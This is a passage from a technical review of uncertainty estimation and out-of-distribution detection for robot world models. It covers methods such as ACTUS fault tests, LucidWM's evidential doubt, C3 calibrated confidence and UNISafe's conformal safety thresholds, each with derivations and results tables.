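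*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to images with fewer independent ways to vary. Such images occupy a very thin region, which can have a high density while containing almost no probability. In the paper's three-dimensional example, a region that receives one sample in a thousand can have ten times the density of the main region if it is 10,000 times thinner in one direction. The paper therefore counts an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its estimated number of local dimensions are high.

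Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed the paradox to the lower pixel variance of the house-number images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested that explanation by adding a little noise to those images. Their variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but their likelihood fell below that of CIFAR-10, so variance can't be the whole explanation.

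They found more broadly that models give higher densities to simpler images. In one model, the ranking of CIFAR-10 images by density had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking by how well they compress as JPEGs. Two models produced nearly the same ranking after training on a single complicated image, but a third did not. Lu, Hao and Chen do not settle what causes the pattern. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in a newer type of image generator. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that the most heavily smoothed recordings of brain activity got the highest likelihoods.

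Reconstruction error has a similar weakness for a simpler reason. A decoder may reproduce a blank wall almost perfectly but lose some of the grain in a familiar wooden block, so the wall has the lower error even if it appears in none of the recordings. In a maze with a newly opened room, Wen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.06 for DreamerV3's reconstruction error, which means the error was almost always lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Treating low error as a sign of novelty wouldn't be safe either, because an unfamiliar room full of clutter would probably raise the error.

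### Testing for one kind of fault

*ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests for one kind of departure from the forecast, a fault that changes the robot's commands before the robot executes them. This makes the method more sensitive to that fault than a general alarm, which has to detect any departure. The method keeps the encoder and the transition model frozen and checks whether the next latent state looks as it would if, for example, the robot had rotated every movement by ten degrees or carried it out at 80 per cent of its size.

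The method rests on two assumptions:

- **A known family of faults.** The same transformation applies to every command and changes slowly if at all. For movements in a plane, the family covers rotation, overall scaling, unequal scaling of the two axes, and shear.
- **A known error pattern.** On a healthy robot, the model's prediction errors average to zero in the latent directions where such a fault would show, after a correction for constant bias. Their spread matches what the researchers measured on healthy runs.

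Let $r_t$ be the difference between the encoder's next latent state and the prediction. The matrix $J_t$ describes how the prediction would move under a small fault of each type, and $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the model's ordinary errors. The test adds up

$$
S=\sum_t J_t^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}r_t,
\qquad
F=\sum_t J_t^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}J_t,
\qquad
\Lambda=\frac{S^\top F^{-1}S}{\kappa},
$$

where $\kappa$ allows for errors that vary more than the simple theory predicts. If there is no fault, $\Lambda$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each fault type. One can therefore choose a threshold that a healthy robot exceeds 5 per cent of the time.

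Summing prediction errors along the direction in which a fault is known to shift them can detect the fault much more reliably than measuring total error. Suppose a latent state has 100 coordinates with independent errors of variance 1, and a fault shifts the state by 0.5 in one known direction at each step. Over 20 steps, the fault raises the expected total squared error from 2,000 to 2,005, but the standard deviation of that total is about 63. The expected sum along the known direction rises from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of only 4.5. Total error can even fall after a fault, for example when a weak motor moves the arm less than commanded and there is less movement to predict.

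Li and colleagues tested 254 faults on three simulated tasks, mostly with LeWorldModel. Over windows of 20 transitions, the measured AUROC was within 0.05 of their theory's prediction. On the weakest faults, plain prediction error had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.60. In streams with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the order of the detection delays also closely matched the predicted order.

After an alarm, the method estimates the fault and plans with commands that cancel it. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

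| Task | Healthy robot | Fault, no correction | Fault, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.862 |
| Moving a cube | 0.520 | 0.378 | 0.432 |

These results pool evidence from 50 episodes with the same fault, which explains why the alarm often came after only the first block of commands. A single robot has to collect that evidence over time. On the cube task, one robot running episodes in sequence obtained, within 16 episodes, 86 per cent of the benefit of knowing the fault. The alarm also prevents needless corrections. Without it, the method wrongly inferred a fault in the healthy cube robot and lowered its success rate by 7.5 percentage points.

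On a real arm, the researchers turned the base joint by ten degrees without its joint sensors registering the change. The wrist-camera model estimated the turn at 10.1 degrees. Correcting for it reduced the typical reaching error from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres, about as close as the arm comes when it repeats the same movement without the fault.

The 5 per cent rate applies to robots whose ordinary errors resemble those in the healthy runs. New lighting or a moved camera could change the encoder's output and break the second assumption. If the change looked like a rotated command, the robot would correct for a fault its arm doesn't have. Li and colleagues check for other disturbances by looking at the prediction error that the known faults leave unexplained. A large remainder can indicate another problem, but it doesn't identify the encoder as the cause. Running more episodes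 in one session also can't reveal a fault smaller than the normal variation between sessions, unless the researchers record healthy runs in that session too.

### Encoder failure or changed physics?

Several signals together can narrow down the cause. The table includes the earlier example of the motionless object with a new colour, along with two new cases in which the images are familiar. Its entries hold if the model is otherwise accurate and the object has been in view for at least one step.

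| What happened | Reconstruction error | One-step error | KL divergence | Distance in pretrained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour, encoded position correct | High | High | Low | High |
| New colour, encoded position wrong | High | High | Low | High |
| Familiar scene, changed physics | Low | High | High | Low |
| Familiar random event | Low | High | High | Low |

Low reconstruction error with high one-step error suggests that the encoder can represent the new image but the transition model did not forecast it. One event can't show whether the physics changed or an ordinary random outcome occurred, but repeated events can. If a block that used to slide half the time slides in 20 pulls out of 20, chance is no longer a good explanation.

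High reconstruction error suggests a problem in the encoder or the decoder, but neither it nor the KL divergence can separate the harmless error from the one that would make a robot arm reach for empty space. The decoder draws the old colour in both of the first two rows, and the KL divergence stays low in the second because the memory already contains the wrong position from the previous image. PP-Mare can't separate them either. It would be low in both rows, since it compares two decoded images and neither contains the new colour.

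A second, independently trained encoder could reveal encoding errors. If the two encoders place the new object at different positions, at least one is wrong, and the robot can detect this before it moves. If both encoders give the same start and end positions for a block, but the transition model predicted a different outcome, the error is less likely to come from the encoders.

The two encoders can still share an error. If both receive the same delayed camera image, they will give the same outdated position. Comparing the likelihood each model assigns to an image would not solve this either. Lu, Hao and Chen found correlations between 0.75 and 0.89 in the likelihood rankings from three quite different image generators, so a second density model may well also assign higher likelihoods to simple images.

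A different sensor provides a more independent check than a second network using the same camera. In the real-arm experiment, the wrist camera showed a rotation of ten degrees and the joint sensors showed none. That contradiction alone would have shown that something was wrong, but a camera twisted on its mount might have produced a similar one. To decide which measurement to trust, the robot would need a third, such as one from a second camera fixed to the table.

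## Can a world model learn how much evidence supports a prediction?

A world model can give the same predicted probabilities for a transition it has seen a thousand times and for one it has never seen. The next camera image shows which predictions were wrong, but only after the robot has acted. In LucidWM, published in September 2026, Wen and colleagues therefore changed the transition model so that, before each action, it outputs both a prediction and an estimate of how much recorded experience supports it.

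### Predictions as counts

Suppose the recordings contain eight transitions from the same latent state and action. One categorical variable of the next latent state fell into class A six times, class B twice and class C never. The evidence is then $e=(6,2,0)$, with a total of $S=8$. LucidWM follows Subjective Logic, a form of probability that also keeps track of how much evidence a belief rests on. It adds a prior of weight $W$, spread evenly over the $K$ classes:

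$$
P_i=\frac{e_i+W/K}{W+S},\qquad u=\frac{W}{W+S}.
$$

With $W=2$, the predicted probabilities $P$ are about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Wen and colleagues call $u$ the doubt. It is the share of the prediction that comes from the prior instead of the recordings, which is 0.2 here. With no recordings, the prediction is uniform and the doubt is 1. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean is $P$, and it narrows as $S$ grows.

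Each combination of state and action has its own count. A robot may have often seen leaning towers and often pulled hard, but if it has never pulled hard on a leaning tower, the doubt for that combination is 1.

A robot can't keep a table of such counts, because the same latent state almost never occurs twice. LucidWM instead computes evidence from the outputs of the transition network. For each categorical variable, a Dreamer-type network already outputs one number $\ell_i$ per class, which it normally converts to probabilities. LucidWM converts each number to a positive amount of evidence, $e_i=\log(1+\exp \ell_i)$, so it needs no extra parameters and no second pass through the network. The doubt of a transition is the average doubt over all the variables.

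### The same 198 units for every transition

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ for the 1 per cent of a uniform distribution in DreamerV3's categorical predictions, the formula has the same form as LucidWM's:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{DreamerV3:}\quad & p_i=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{softmax}(\ell)_i+\varepsilon/K\\
\text{LucidWM:}\quad & P_i=(1-u)\,e_i/S+u/K .
\end{aligned}
$$

DreamerV3's fixed $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes the place of the uncertainty term $2/(2+S)$, where $S$ is the amount of evidence. Setting the two equal gives $S=198$, so on this reading DreamerV3 treats every transition as if 198 units of evidence supported it, including transitions it has never encountered.

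The number 198 depends on the choice of $W$. With $W=1$ it would be 99. DreamerV3 uses the 1 per cent only to keep every class's probability above zero, so the evidence count is Wen and colleagues' interpretation. Their main point, that the count is constant, holds for any $W$.

The total determines how far the true probabilities are likely to be from the predicted ones. In the three-class example, the expected squared distance is 0.044 with 8 units of evidence and 0.0024 with 198, although the prediction is the same.

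### A penalty on unsupported evidence

Ordinary training can't determine the total amount of evidence, because it compares the predicted probabilities with the posterior, and many totals give the same probabilities. In the example, totals of 8, 18 and 198 can all produce exactly the same probabilities (0.67, 0.27 and 0.07), so the training loss is equal for all of them.

LucidWM therefore adds a penalty for every categorical variable $g$:

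$$
\mathcal L_u=\beta_u\sum_g \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{Dir}\big(e^g+\tfrac WK\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}\big(\tfrac WK\big)\Big).
$$

The penalty is zero when there is no evidence and, for a given prediction, grows with the total evidence. The prediction loss pushes the total up, because a network with little evidence can only make nearly uniform predictions. To give class C a probability as low as 0.07, the network needs at least 8 units of evidence. The penalty removes any evidence beyond what the prediction requires. With $\beta_u=0.1$, the doubt in the example settles at about 0.24, slightly above the 0.2 calculated from the count.

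LucidWM also changes how the model uses a new image. A linear layer computes evidence from the image's features, and the model adds it to the evidence from the prediction. If the image contributes $(4,0,0)$, the total rises to 12 and the doubt falls to 0.14. Because the model only adds evidence, even an image that contradicts the prediction lowers the doubt. If the image contributed $(0,0,8)$, all for the class that never occurred, the doubt would fall to 0.11. A conflict between prediction and image can therefore raise the doubt only at the next transition, if that transition starts from a latent state with little evidence.

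### Trust along an imagined rollout

With $\bar u_k$ for the doubt of step $k$, averaged over the variables, LucidWM gives each imagined step a trust $\tau_k$ and multiplies these along the rollout:

$$
\tau_k=\frac{1-\bar u_k}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad C_n=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\tau_k .
$$

Suppose a rollout of eight steps has a doubt of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 everywhere else. The trust is 1 for two steps, falls to 0.61 and then to 0.37, and stays there. A signal that scores each step separately would be back to normal at step 5. Accumulating trust over the rollout therefore helps when a transition model pulls the rollout back towards familiar latent states, but only if the doubt rises before the rollout returns.

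LucidWM trains the policy using a weighted average of value estimates from different rollout lengths. It multiplies the weight passed on at each step by that step's trust. In the example, the weight of the eight-step estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.26, and most of the difference goes to the estimates that end at steps 3 and 4. These shorter estimates rely more on the value function, so the change helps only if the model's errors after the doubtful steps are large compared with the value function's error.

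Trust also falls during ordinary rollouts. On the cheetah task, the doubt for a one-step prediction was 0.093 after 180,000 training steps. If doubt stayed at that level, trust would fall to 0.27 after 15 imagined steps, however accurate the predictions were.

To test whether low trust identifies wrong predictions, Wen and colleagues generated imagined rollouts from real states and discarded the 20 per cent of steps with the lowest trust. When they ranked all the steps together, depth alone worked about as well as trust, because later predictions are generally worse. They then ranked steps only against others at the same depth. Over ten runs on four control tasks, discarding by trust reduced the average error by 11.0 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for the doubt of a single step and 3.6 per cent for the entropy of the prediction. Trust therefore provides some information about error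 that depth does not, but the effect is modest.

### Opening a sealed room

Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with other signals in two tests, each on four base models. Two of the models, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, have recurrent memories, and R2-Dreamer has no decoder. The other two, EMERALD and OC-STORM, use transformers.

In the first test, the models trained on 64-by-64-pixel images of a maze with one room sealed. The researchers then opened the room and sent the agent along scripted routes, so that every signal was computed from the same images. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating images of the opened room from familiar ones, averaged over five random seeds.

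| Signal | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | EMERALD | OC-STORM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LucidWM's doubt | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Same formula, ordinary training | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| KL divergence | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.06 | – | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| One-step prediction error | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
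| RND on the latent state | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| RND on the encoder's output | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Separate evidential network | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Latent ensemble of five heads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Three samples from one model | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Three separate models | 0.21 | – | – | – |

LucidWM scored highest on every base model. The training matters, since the same formula did much worse on models trained in the usual way (second row).

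Reconstruction error, however, scored far below 0.5 because it was usually lower for images of the opened room than for the others. Low error isn't a safe sign of novelty in general, but using it as one here would have scored 0.94 on DreamerV3, 0.95 on EMERALD and 0.91 on OC-STORM, better than LucidWM on two of the three. These scores suggest that the images of the opened room differ from the others in some simple way, probably because they are plainer and easier to reconstruct. The test therefore can't fully separate a response to unfamiliarity from a response to plain images.

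A second change to the maze, repainting the walls of a familiar room without moving them, is a partial check. The researchers tried 28 alarm rules, which differed in the threshold for doubt and in how long doubt had to stay above it. LucidWM raised an alarm in the repainted room under all 28 rules, and the same formula applied to the ordinary model did so under four. A stricter test would add a familiar room as plain as the opened one and an unfamiliar, cluttered room.

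### Corrupting imagined actions

In the second test, each model generated rollouts from real states, first with the true actions and then with random ones. The result is the signal's value with random actions divided by its value with the true actions, so a ratio of 1 means the signal did not respond to the change. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios across three control tasks (walker, cheetah and pendulum) and Crafter, an open-world survival game.

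| Signal | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | EMERALD | OC-STORM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LucidWM's doubt | 1.30–2.33 | 1.15–3.11 | 1.34–3.67 | over 2, up to 5.62 |
| Same formula, ordinary training | 0.70–1.00 | 0.81–1.19 | 1.01–1.10 | 1.03–1.16 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 1.02–1.14 | 0.88–1.02 | 1.02–1.55 | 1.27–2.74 |
| One minus the highest probability | 0.97–1.14 | 0.87–1.02 | 1.03–1.67 | 1.14–2.14 |
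| Mahalanobis distance | 0.88–1.10 | 1.01–2.45 | 0.89–2.58 | 0.82–1.12 |
| Distance to nearest training states | 0.93–1.07 | 0.94–1.14 | 0.89–1.80 | 0.89–0.98 |
| RND | 0.80–1.02 | 1.05–1.36 | 1.01–1.87 | 0.85–2.48 |
| Separate evidential network | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Latent ensemble | 0.91–1.04 | 0.96–1.33 | 1.01–1.72 | 0.86–4.18 |
| Dropout, 20 passes | 0.99–1.07 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.05–0.97 | 0.61–4.37 |
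| Laplace method, 20 passes | 0.84–1.01 | 1.01–1.37 | 0.06–0.97 | 0.55–1.08 |
| Earlier copies of the model | 0.93–0.95 | 1.06 (Crafter) | 0.16–1.00 | 0.80 (Crafter) |

The Laplace method samples slightly different network weights and measures how much the predictions vary. LucidWM had the largest ratio in all 16 combinations of model and task, though in Crafter with R2-Dreamer its ratio was only slightly higher than the Laplace method's (1.15 versus 1.14).

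A ratio is a poor way to compare signals with different baselines. Suppose one signal rises from 0.02 to 0.05, and a second, which is always the first plus 1, rises from 1.02 to 1.05. Both rank every case the same way, so they detect corruption equally well, but their ratios are 2.5 and 1.03. LucidWM's doubt can be as low as 0.01, so a small absolute rise can give a large ratio. Comparing the signals' AUROCs would have been fairer. The test also measures whether a signal responds to random actions, which is easier than tracking the size of the prediction error.

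The control results may be weak evidence about learning from pixels. Wen and colleagues say their environments include both images and direct body measurements, but they don't say which of these each control task in this table used. The maze results are better evidence.

An agent can also act on the doubt by turning around when the doubt stays above the alarm threshold for three images in a row. In a single pair of runs through a maze where part of a dead end had new paint, an agent with this rule reached its goal in 190 steps, and the same agent without it took 362. In a separate experiment on the cheetah task, the doubt crossed its threshold before each of 20 consecutive falls, typically four steps ahead. That count leaves out false alarms. A larger experiment in Crafter, with 50 random seeds, found a smaller benefit. Choosing among imagined futures by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to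 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

Wen and colleagues ran all these comparisons themselves, including the competing signals, and no independent group appears to have replicated them yet.

### The objection to evidential training

LucidWM is a form of evidential deep learning, in which a single network learns to output a distribution over probabilities. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that data don't show what this distribution should be. For example, no coin toss shows how uncertain an observer should be about the probability of heads, even though repeated tosses reveal that probability. The right amount of uncertainty also depends on the observer's prior knowledge and assumptions.

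Their coin example shows what happens if a network learns the distribution by minimising a loss anyway. Let $\theta$ be the probability of heads, with mean $\bar\theta$ under the network's distribution, and let $y$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The average squared loss is

$$
\mathbb E\big[(\theta-y)^2\big]=(\bar\theta-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).
$$

The network can always lower this loss by reducing the variance. The loss is therefore lowest when the network assigns all probability to $\theta=0.75$, whether the data are three heads in four tosses or 3,000 heads in 4,000.

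A penalty on certainty, like LucidWM's, prevents this collapse, but its strength may then determine the size of the network's uncertainty estimates. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) show in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that common penalties of this kind fix a total uncertainty budget over the training examples.

Jürgens and colleagues also propose a standard for testing evidential uncertainty. If you could collect many new training sets of the same size and train an ordinary network on each, the spread of the predictions would show how much they depend on the particular data. They created 100 such training sets for a simple classification problem with artificial data and compared the spread with the evidential networks' uncertainty. The two differed substantially, especially where there were no training data, and none of the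 six penalty strengths they tried removed the gap. They conclude that the evidential values are meaningful only when compared with each other, for example to tell which of two inputs is more uncertain. Such comparisons are enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, which may be why evidential methods often do well at it.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, likewise argue that evidential methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Their argument builds on earlier findings that the epistemic uncertainty reported by these methods doesn't vanish even with infinite data.

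Wen and colleagues accept that the ordinary loss can't determine the amount of evidence, but argue that LucidWM's penalty has only a small influence on the estimate. They prove that for a state and action with $N$ recorded transitions, the penalty raises the doubt above a baseline by an amount proportional to $\beta_u/N$, which shrinks as recordings accumulate. The posterior that the transition model learns to match sets this baseline, so $\beta_u$ doesn't affect it. If there are no recordings, the doubt is 1.

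However, the level of doubt doesn't always reflect the amount of experience. According to their proof, the doubt is at least $K$ times the smallest class probability in the posterior. For the eight transitions with counts $(6,2,0)$, this minimum is 0.2, the same as the doubt calculated from the number of transitions. With counts of $(4,2,2)$, it would be 0.8. After 8,000 transitions in those proportions, it would still be 0.75, although the doubt calculated from the number of transitions would be 0.0002. Randomness spread over every class thus looks like a lack of experience, which is the failure that Shen and colleagues describe. Wen and colleagues note that their method overestimates doubt when every class has occurred. The problem may be rarer with 32 classes per variable, because the doubt can be low if even one class almost never occurs.

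The proof also treats each state-action pair separately and holds the posterior fixed, whereas in a real network all pairs share weights and the posterior changes during training. Wen and colleagues expect the penalty to lower the evidence for unrecorded pairs through the shared weights, but they support this with experiments rather than a proof.

An alarm needs only relative uncertainty values, because its threshold can be set using familiar images. The trust calculation also needs their absolute size to be right, because it multiplies them and uses the product as a weight. In one cheetah run, the one-step prediction error fell to about a twenty-fifth of its original size during training, but the estimated uncertainty only halved, so its size was a poor guide to the size of the error.

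Like disagreement, LucidWM's doubt also can't distinguish a strange image from a familiar one if the encoder gives both the same latent state.

### Calibrated confidence for generated video

Without a correct answer to learn from, a model can instead predict something that can be checked against a recording. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that generates video of a robot from a starting image and a list of actions. Its method, C3, estimates the probability that each small part of the generated video is accurate, meaning that its latent value is within a chosen distance of the real video's.

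The video model works in the latent space of a pretrained encoder. A second network reads the video model's internal features, along with the action and the chosen distance, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for every latent value. This network needs only one generated video. In one version, its training loss is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 if the value was accurate and 0 if not. If 70 per cent of similar predictions are accurate, the expected loss is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7 and 0.25 for a confidence of 0.9. The loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probability. The objection of Bengs and colleagues doesn't apply, because each recorded video provides the correct $y$.

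To measure calibration, Mei and colleagues grouped the predictions by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that were accurate. The average gap was 0.07 on test recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot manipulation data with three camera views. They also recorded 50 new runs on a real robot arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. The gap rose to 0.10 on these runs, so the confidence was still fairly well calibrated. In one example with extreme lighting, the video model changed the colours back towards those in its training data, and C3 gave the recoloured areas low confidence.

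A well-calibrated confidence signal may not show which predictions are wrong. If 80 per cent of values are accurate, a network that always outputs 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the accurate values from the wrong ones. C3 does better, but its confidence had only a modest correlation with the size of the error. For the version that accepts any chosen distance, the correlation was −0.17 on Bridge, another set of robot recordings, and −0.15 on DROID. It should be negative, since confidence should fall as error rises.

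In a separate comparison, C3's correlation with error was −0.36. The researchers also generated several videos from one model and measured how much they varied, as a substitute for a true ensemble that needs less computation. That variation had a slightly stronger correlation with error, 0.42, but it takes more computation than C3 because the model has to generate every video.

The theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only if the data resemble the training data and the second network has learned the best possible answer. The results on the 50 new runs, ten for each type of change, are therefore experimental evidence. The encoder also limits what C3 can detect, because accuracy means agreement with the encoded version of the real video. If the encoder drops an object's colour, a wrong colour doesn't count as an error.

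### Several possible futures behind an obstacle

C3's confidence combines uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge with uncertainty from what the camera can't see. In one example, confidence was low for the area hidden behind the robot's arm. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty from what the camera can't see to decide where a robot should look.

Suppose a robot has to reach a fridge that is outside its view. A model that predicts a single future may place the fridge wherever it usually stood in the training data. EpicWorldModel instead turns random noise into samples of the future latent state, so different noise can put the fridge in different places. For each candidate sequence of actions, it draws ten samples and calculates their variance $\mathcal U$, averaged over the latent coordinates. The planner then minimises

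$$
\sum_{i=1}^{10}\|\hat z_i-z_{\text{goal}}\|^2-\beta\,\mathcal U ,
$$

where $\hat z_i$ is a sampled future and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the encoded image of the goal. The first term favours actions that lead towards the goal, and the second favours actions with uncertain results, which often means turning towards parts of the room the robot hasn't seen.

This variance can be high even when there is plenty of evidence. Suppose a robot has opened 1,000 similar drawers and found a cup in half of them. A true count of experience gives a doubt of 0.002 for the next drawer, because the robot has good evidence about the odds. Calibrated confidence in any one predicted interior would be about 0.5, and EpicWorldModel's samples should be split between drawers with and without a cup. For a kind of drawer the robot has never opened, the count gives a doubt of 1. The samples could still agree, because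 they all come from one network and nothing in its training makes them spread out on unfamiliar inputs.

Feng and colleagues tested the planner in simulated kitchens and measured how much of the goal was visible at the start. They used LeWorldModel, which predicts one future, as the baseline. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

| Share of goal visible | LeWorldModel | Several futures, no bonus | Several futures, with bonus |
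|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 50% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50–80% | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80–95% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Over 95% | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

The bonus helped most when the goal was hidden and did not help when the goal was fully visible. However, six attempts are very few. If the attempts were independent, a difference at least as large as the one between one and five successes would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

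In a larger comparison of 60 attempts per method, LeWorldModel succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts, predicting several futures without the uncertainty bonus succeeded in 72 per cent, and predicting several futures with the bonus succeeded in 80 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting several futures instead of one, and the bonus added less.

The bonus also depends on the robot being able to resolve the uncertainty by looking. Feng and colleagues justify it by treating the random noise as an unknown fact about the world, so all the variance counts as information to gain. This is reasonable for a hidden fridge, whose position the robot learns when it turns, but not for a flickering screen, whose next image remains unpredictable however long the robot watches. With enough data, Plan2Explore's disagreement should fall to zero for such a screen, but EpicWorldModel's variance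 would stay high and keep attracting the robot.

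## What does a calibrated uncertainty threshold guarantee?

To act on an uncertainty signal, a robot needs a threshold above which it treats a prediction as unreliable. Seo and colleagues used conformal prediction to set this threshold for UNISafe, their safety filter for the Jenga robot. This statistical method limits how often new data of a familiar kind will exceed the threshold. It gives no guarantee about the encoder, the failure classifier or the policy that takes over after an alarm, all of which also affect whether the tower stays up.

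### A value for the worst future moment

A latent safety filter has three learned parts. The failure classifier gives each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is positive for a safe state and negative for a failure such as a fallen tower. The safety value $V(z)$ is the lowest margin that the robot will encounter from that state onwards if it acts as safely as it can. The fallback policy chooses the actions that keep this lowest margin as high as possible. With $z'$ for the predicted state after action $a$, the value satisfies

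$$
V(z)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\big\}.
$$

The filter uses the lowest margin in a sequence, rather than the sum, as it would if it added up rewards. Suppose one way of pulling a block leads to margins of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, and another to 0.9, −0.2 and 0.9. The second has the higher sum (1.6 against 1.3), but the tower falls halfway through. The lowest margins are 0.3 and −0.2, so the filter allows the first and rejects the second.

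When an operator proposes an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and the filter looks up that state's safety value. If the value is above a small margin (0.1 in the block simulation, 0.05 for Jenga), the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the robot follows the fallback policy.

The filter learns $V$ and the fallback policy by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts of up to 20 steps for the simulated car and 30 for the block tasks. If the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome, as it did for the car in the forbidden region, both are therefore trained on that error.

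### High disagreement as a failure

UNISafe treats an unreliable prediction as another kind of failure. Let $u$ be the disagreement about the transition that led to $z$, measured by the Jensen–Rényi divergence, and let $\epsilon$ be the threshold. The new margin is

$$
\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\},
$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With $\kappa=1$, a threshold of 0.4 and a disagreement of 0.6, the margin is at most −0.2, even if the classifier gives the predicted state 0.9.

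The safety value then reflects future disagreement. If every continuation of a pull leads to unfamiliar movements, the value is negative before disagreement becomes high, so the filter can intervene early. The value also reflects brief rises in disagreement that a check at the end of the rollout would miss.

LOMPO's penalty is weaker in this respect because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Seo and colleagues trained a LOMPO policy on their simulated block task, using the same divergence for its penalty, and the policy failed in 63 per cent of attempts. When UNISafe filtered its actions, the policy failed in 26 per cent of attempts and left 33 per cent unfinished.

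### From thirty recordings to a threshold

The filter interrupts ordinary movements if the threshold is too low and lets unfamiliar ones through if it is too high. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything unfamiliar, so Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on familiar data alone, using recordings they held back from training.

Successive transitions in a recording depend on one another, so they can't be treated as independent samples. The calibration therefore reduces each recording to a single score. For Jenga, this is the level of disagreement that at most 10 per cent of the recording's transitions exceed. Using the highest disagreement in each recording would give a stricter guarantee, but a single noisy spike could determine the score. Seo and colleagues found that using the highest value raised the threshold and let too many unfamiliar transitions pass.

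Suppose there are $N$ calibration scores and one score from a new recording. The method assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the $N+1$ scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks, so

$$
\mathbb P\big(S_{\text{new}}\le S_{(k)}\big)\ge\frac{k}{N+1},
$$

where $S_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration score. To make this probability at least $1-\alpha$, one chooses

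$$
k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil .
$$

Jenga had 30 calibration recordings and an error level of 10 per cent. Since $0.9\times31=27.9$, the threshold is the 28th smallest score, and the probability that a new score is at or below it is $28/31$, or about 0.903. This probability doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the ensemble. With fewer than nine recordings, however, no finite threshold can guarantee a 10 per cent error level, because the required rank exceeds the number of recordings, $N$.

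The guarantee for Jenga has two levels:

$$
\mathbb P\big(\text{at least 90\% of the new recording's transitions have } u\le\epsilon\big)\ge 0.9 .
$$

Even at the 10 per cent level, the guarantee allows an average of 19 per cent of the transitions in a familiar recording to cause false alarms. This happens if 10 per cent of transitions exceed the threshold in nine of every ten recordings, and all transitions exceed it in the remaining one.

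### Coverage for one particular calibration set

The figure of 0.903 is an average over all the sets of 30 recordings that the researchers might have collected. Once they collect one set and choose the threshold from it, the share of new recordings that pass, called the coverage, is a fixed but unknown number.

The distribution of the coverage follows from the same ranking argument. If we replace each score with its percentile among all possible familiar recordings, the 30 calibration scores become 30 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the 28th smallest of these numbers, so it follows a Beta(28, 3) distribution. The table shows the results of this calculation for all three tasks.

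| Task | Recordings | Error level | Rank chosen | Coverage | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Simulated car | 500 | 5% | 476 | Beta(476, 25) | 0.950 | 0.010 |
| Simulated blocks | 100 | 5% | 96 | Beta(96, 5) | 0.950 | 0.021 |
| Jenga | 30 | 10% | 28 | Beta(28, 3) | 0.903 | 0.052 |

For Jenga, the coverage has a 41 per cent chance of being below 0.90 and a 4 per cent chance of being below 0.80. The formula Seo and colleagues give for this distribution has the error level for transitions within a recording where it should have the level for whole recordings. This doesn't change the numbers, because the two levels are equal in every task.

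### What the guarantee leaves out

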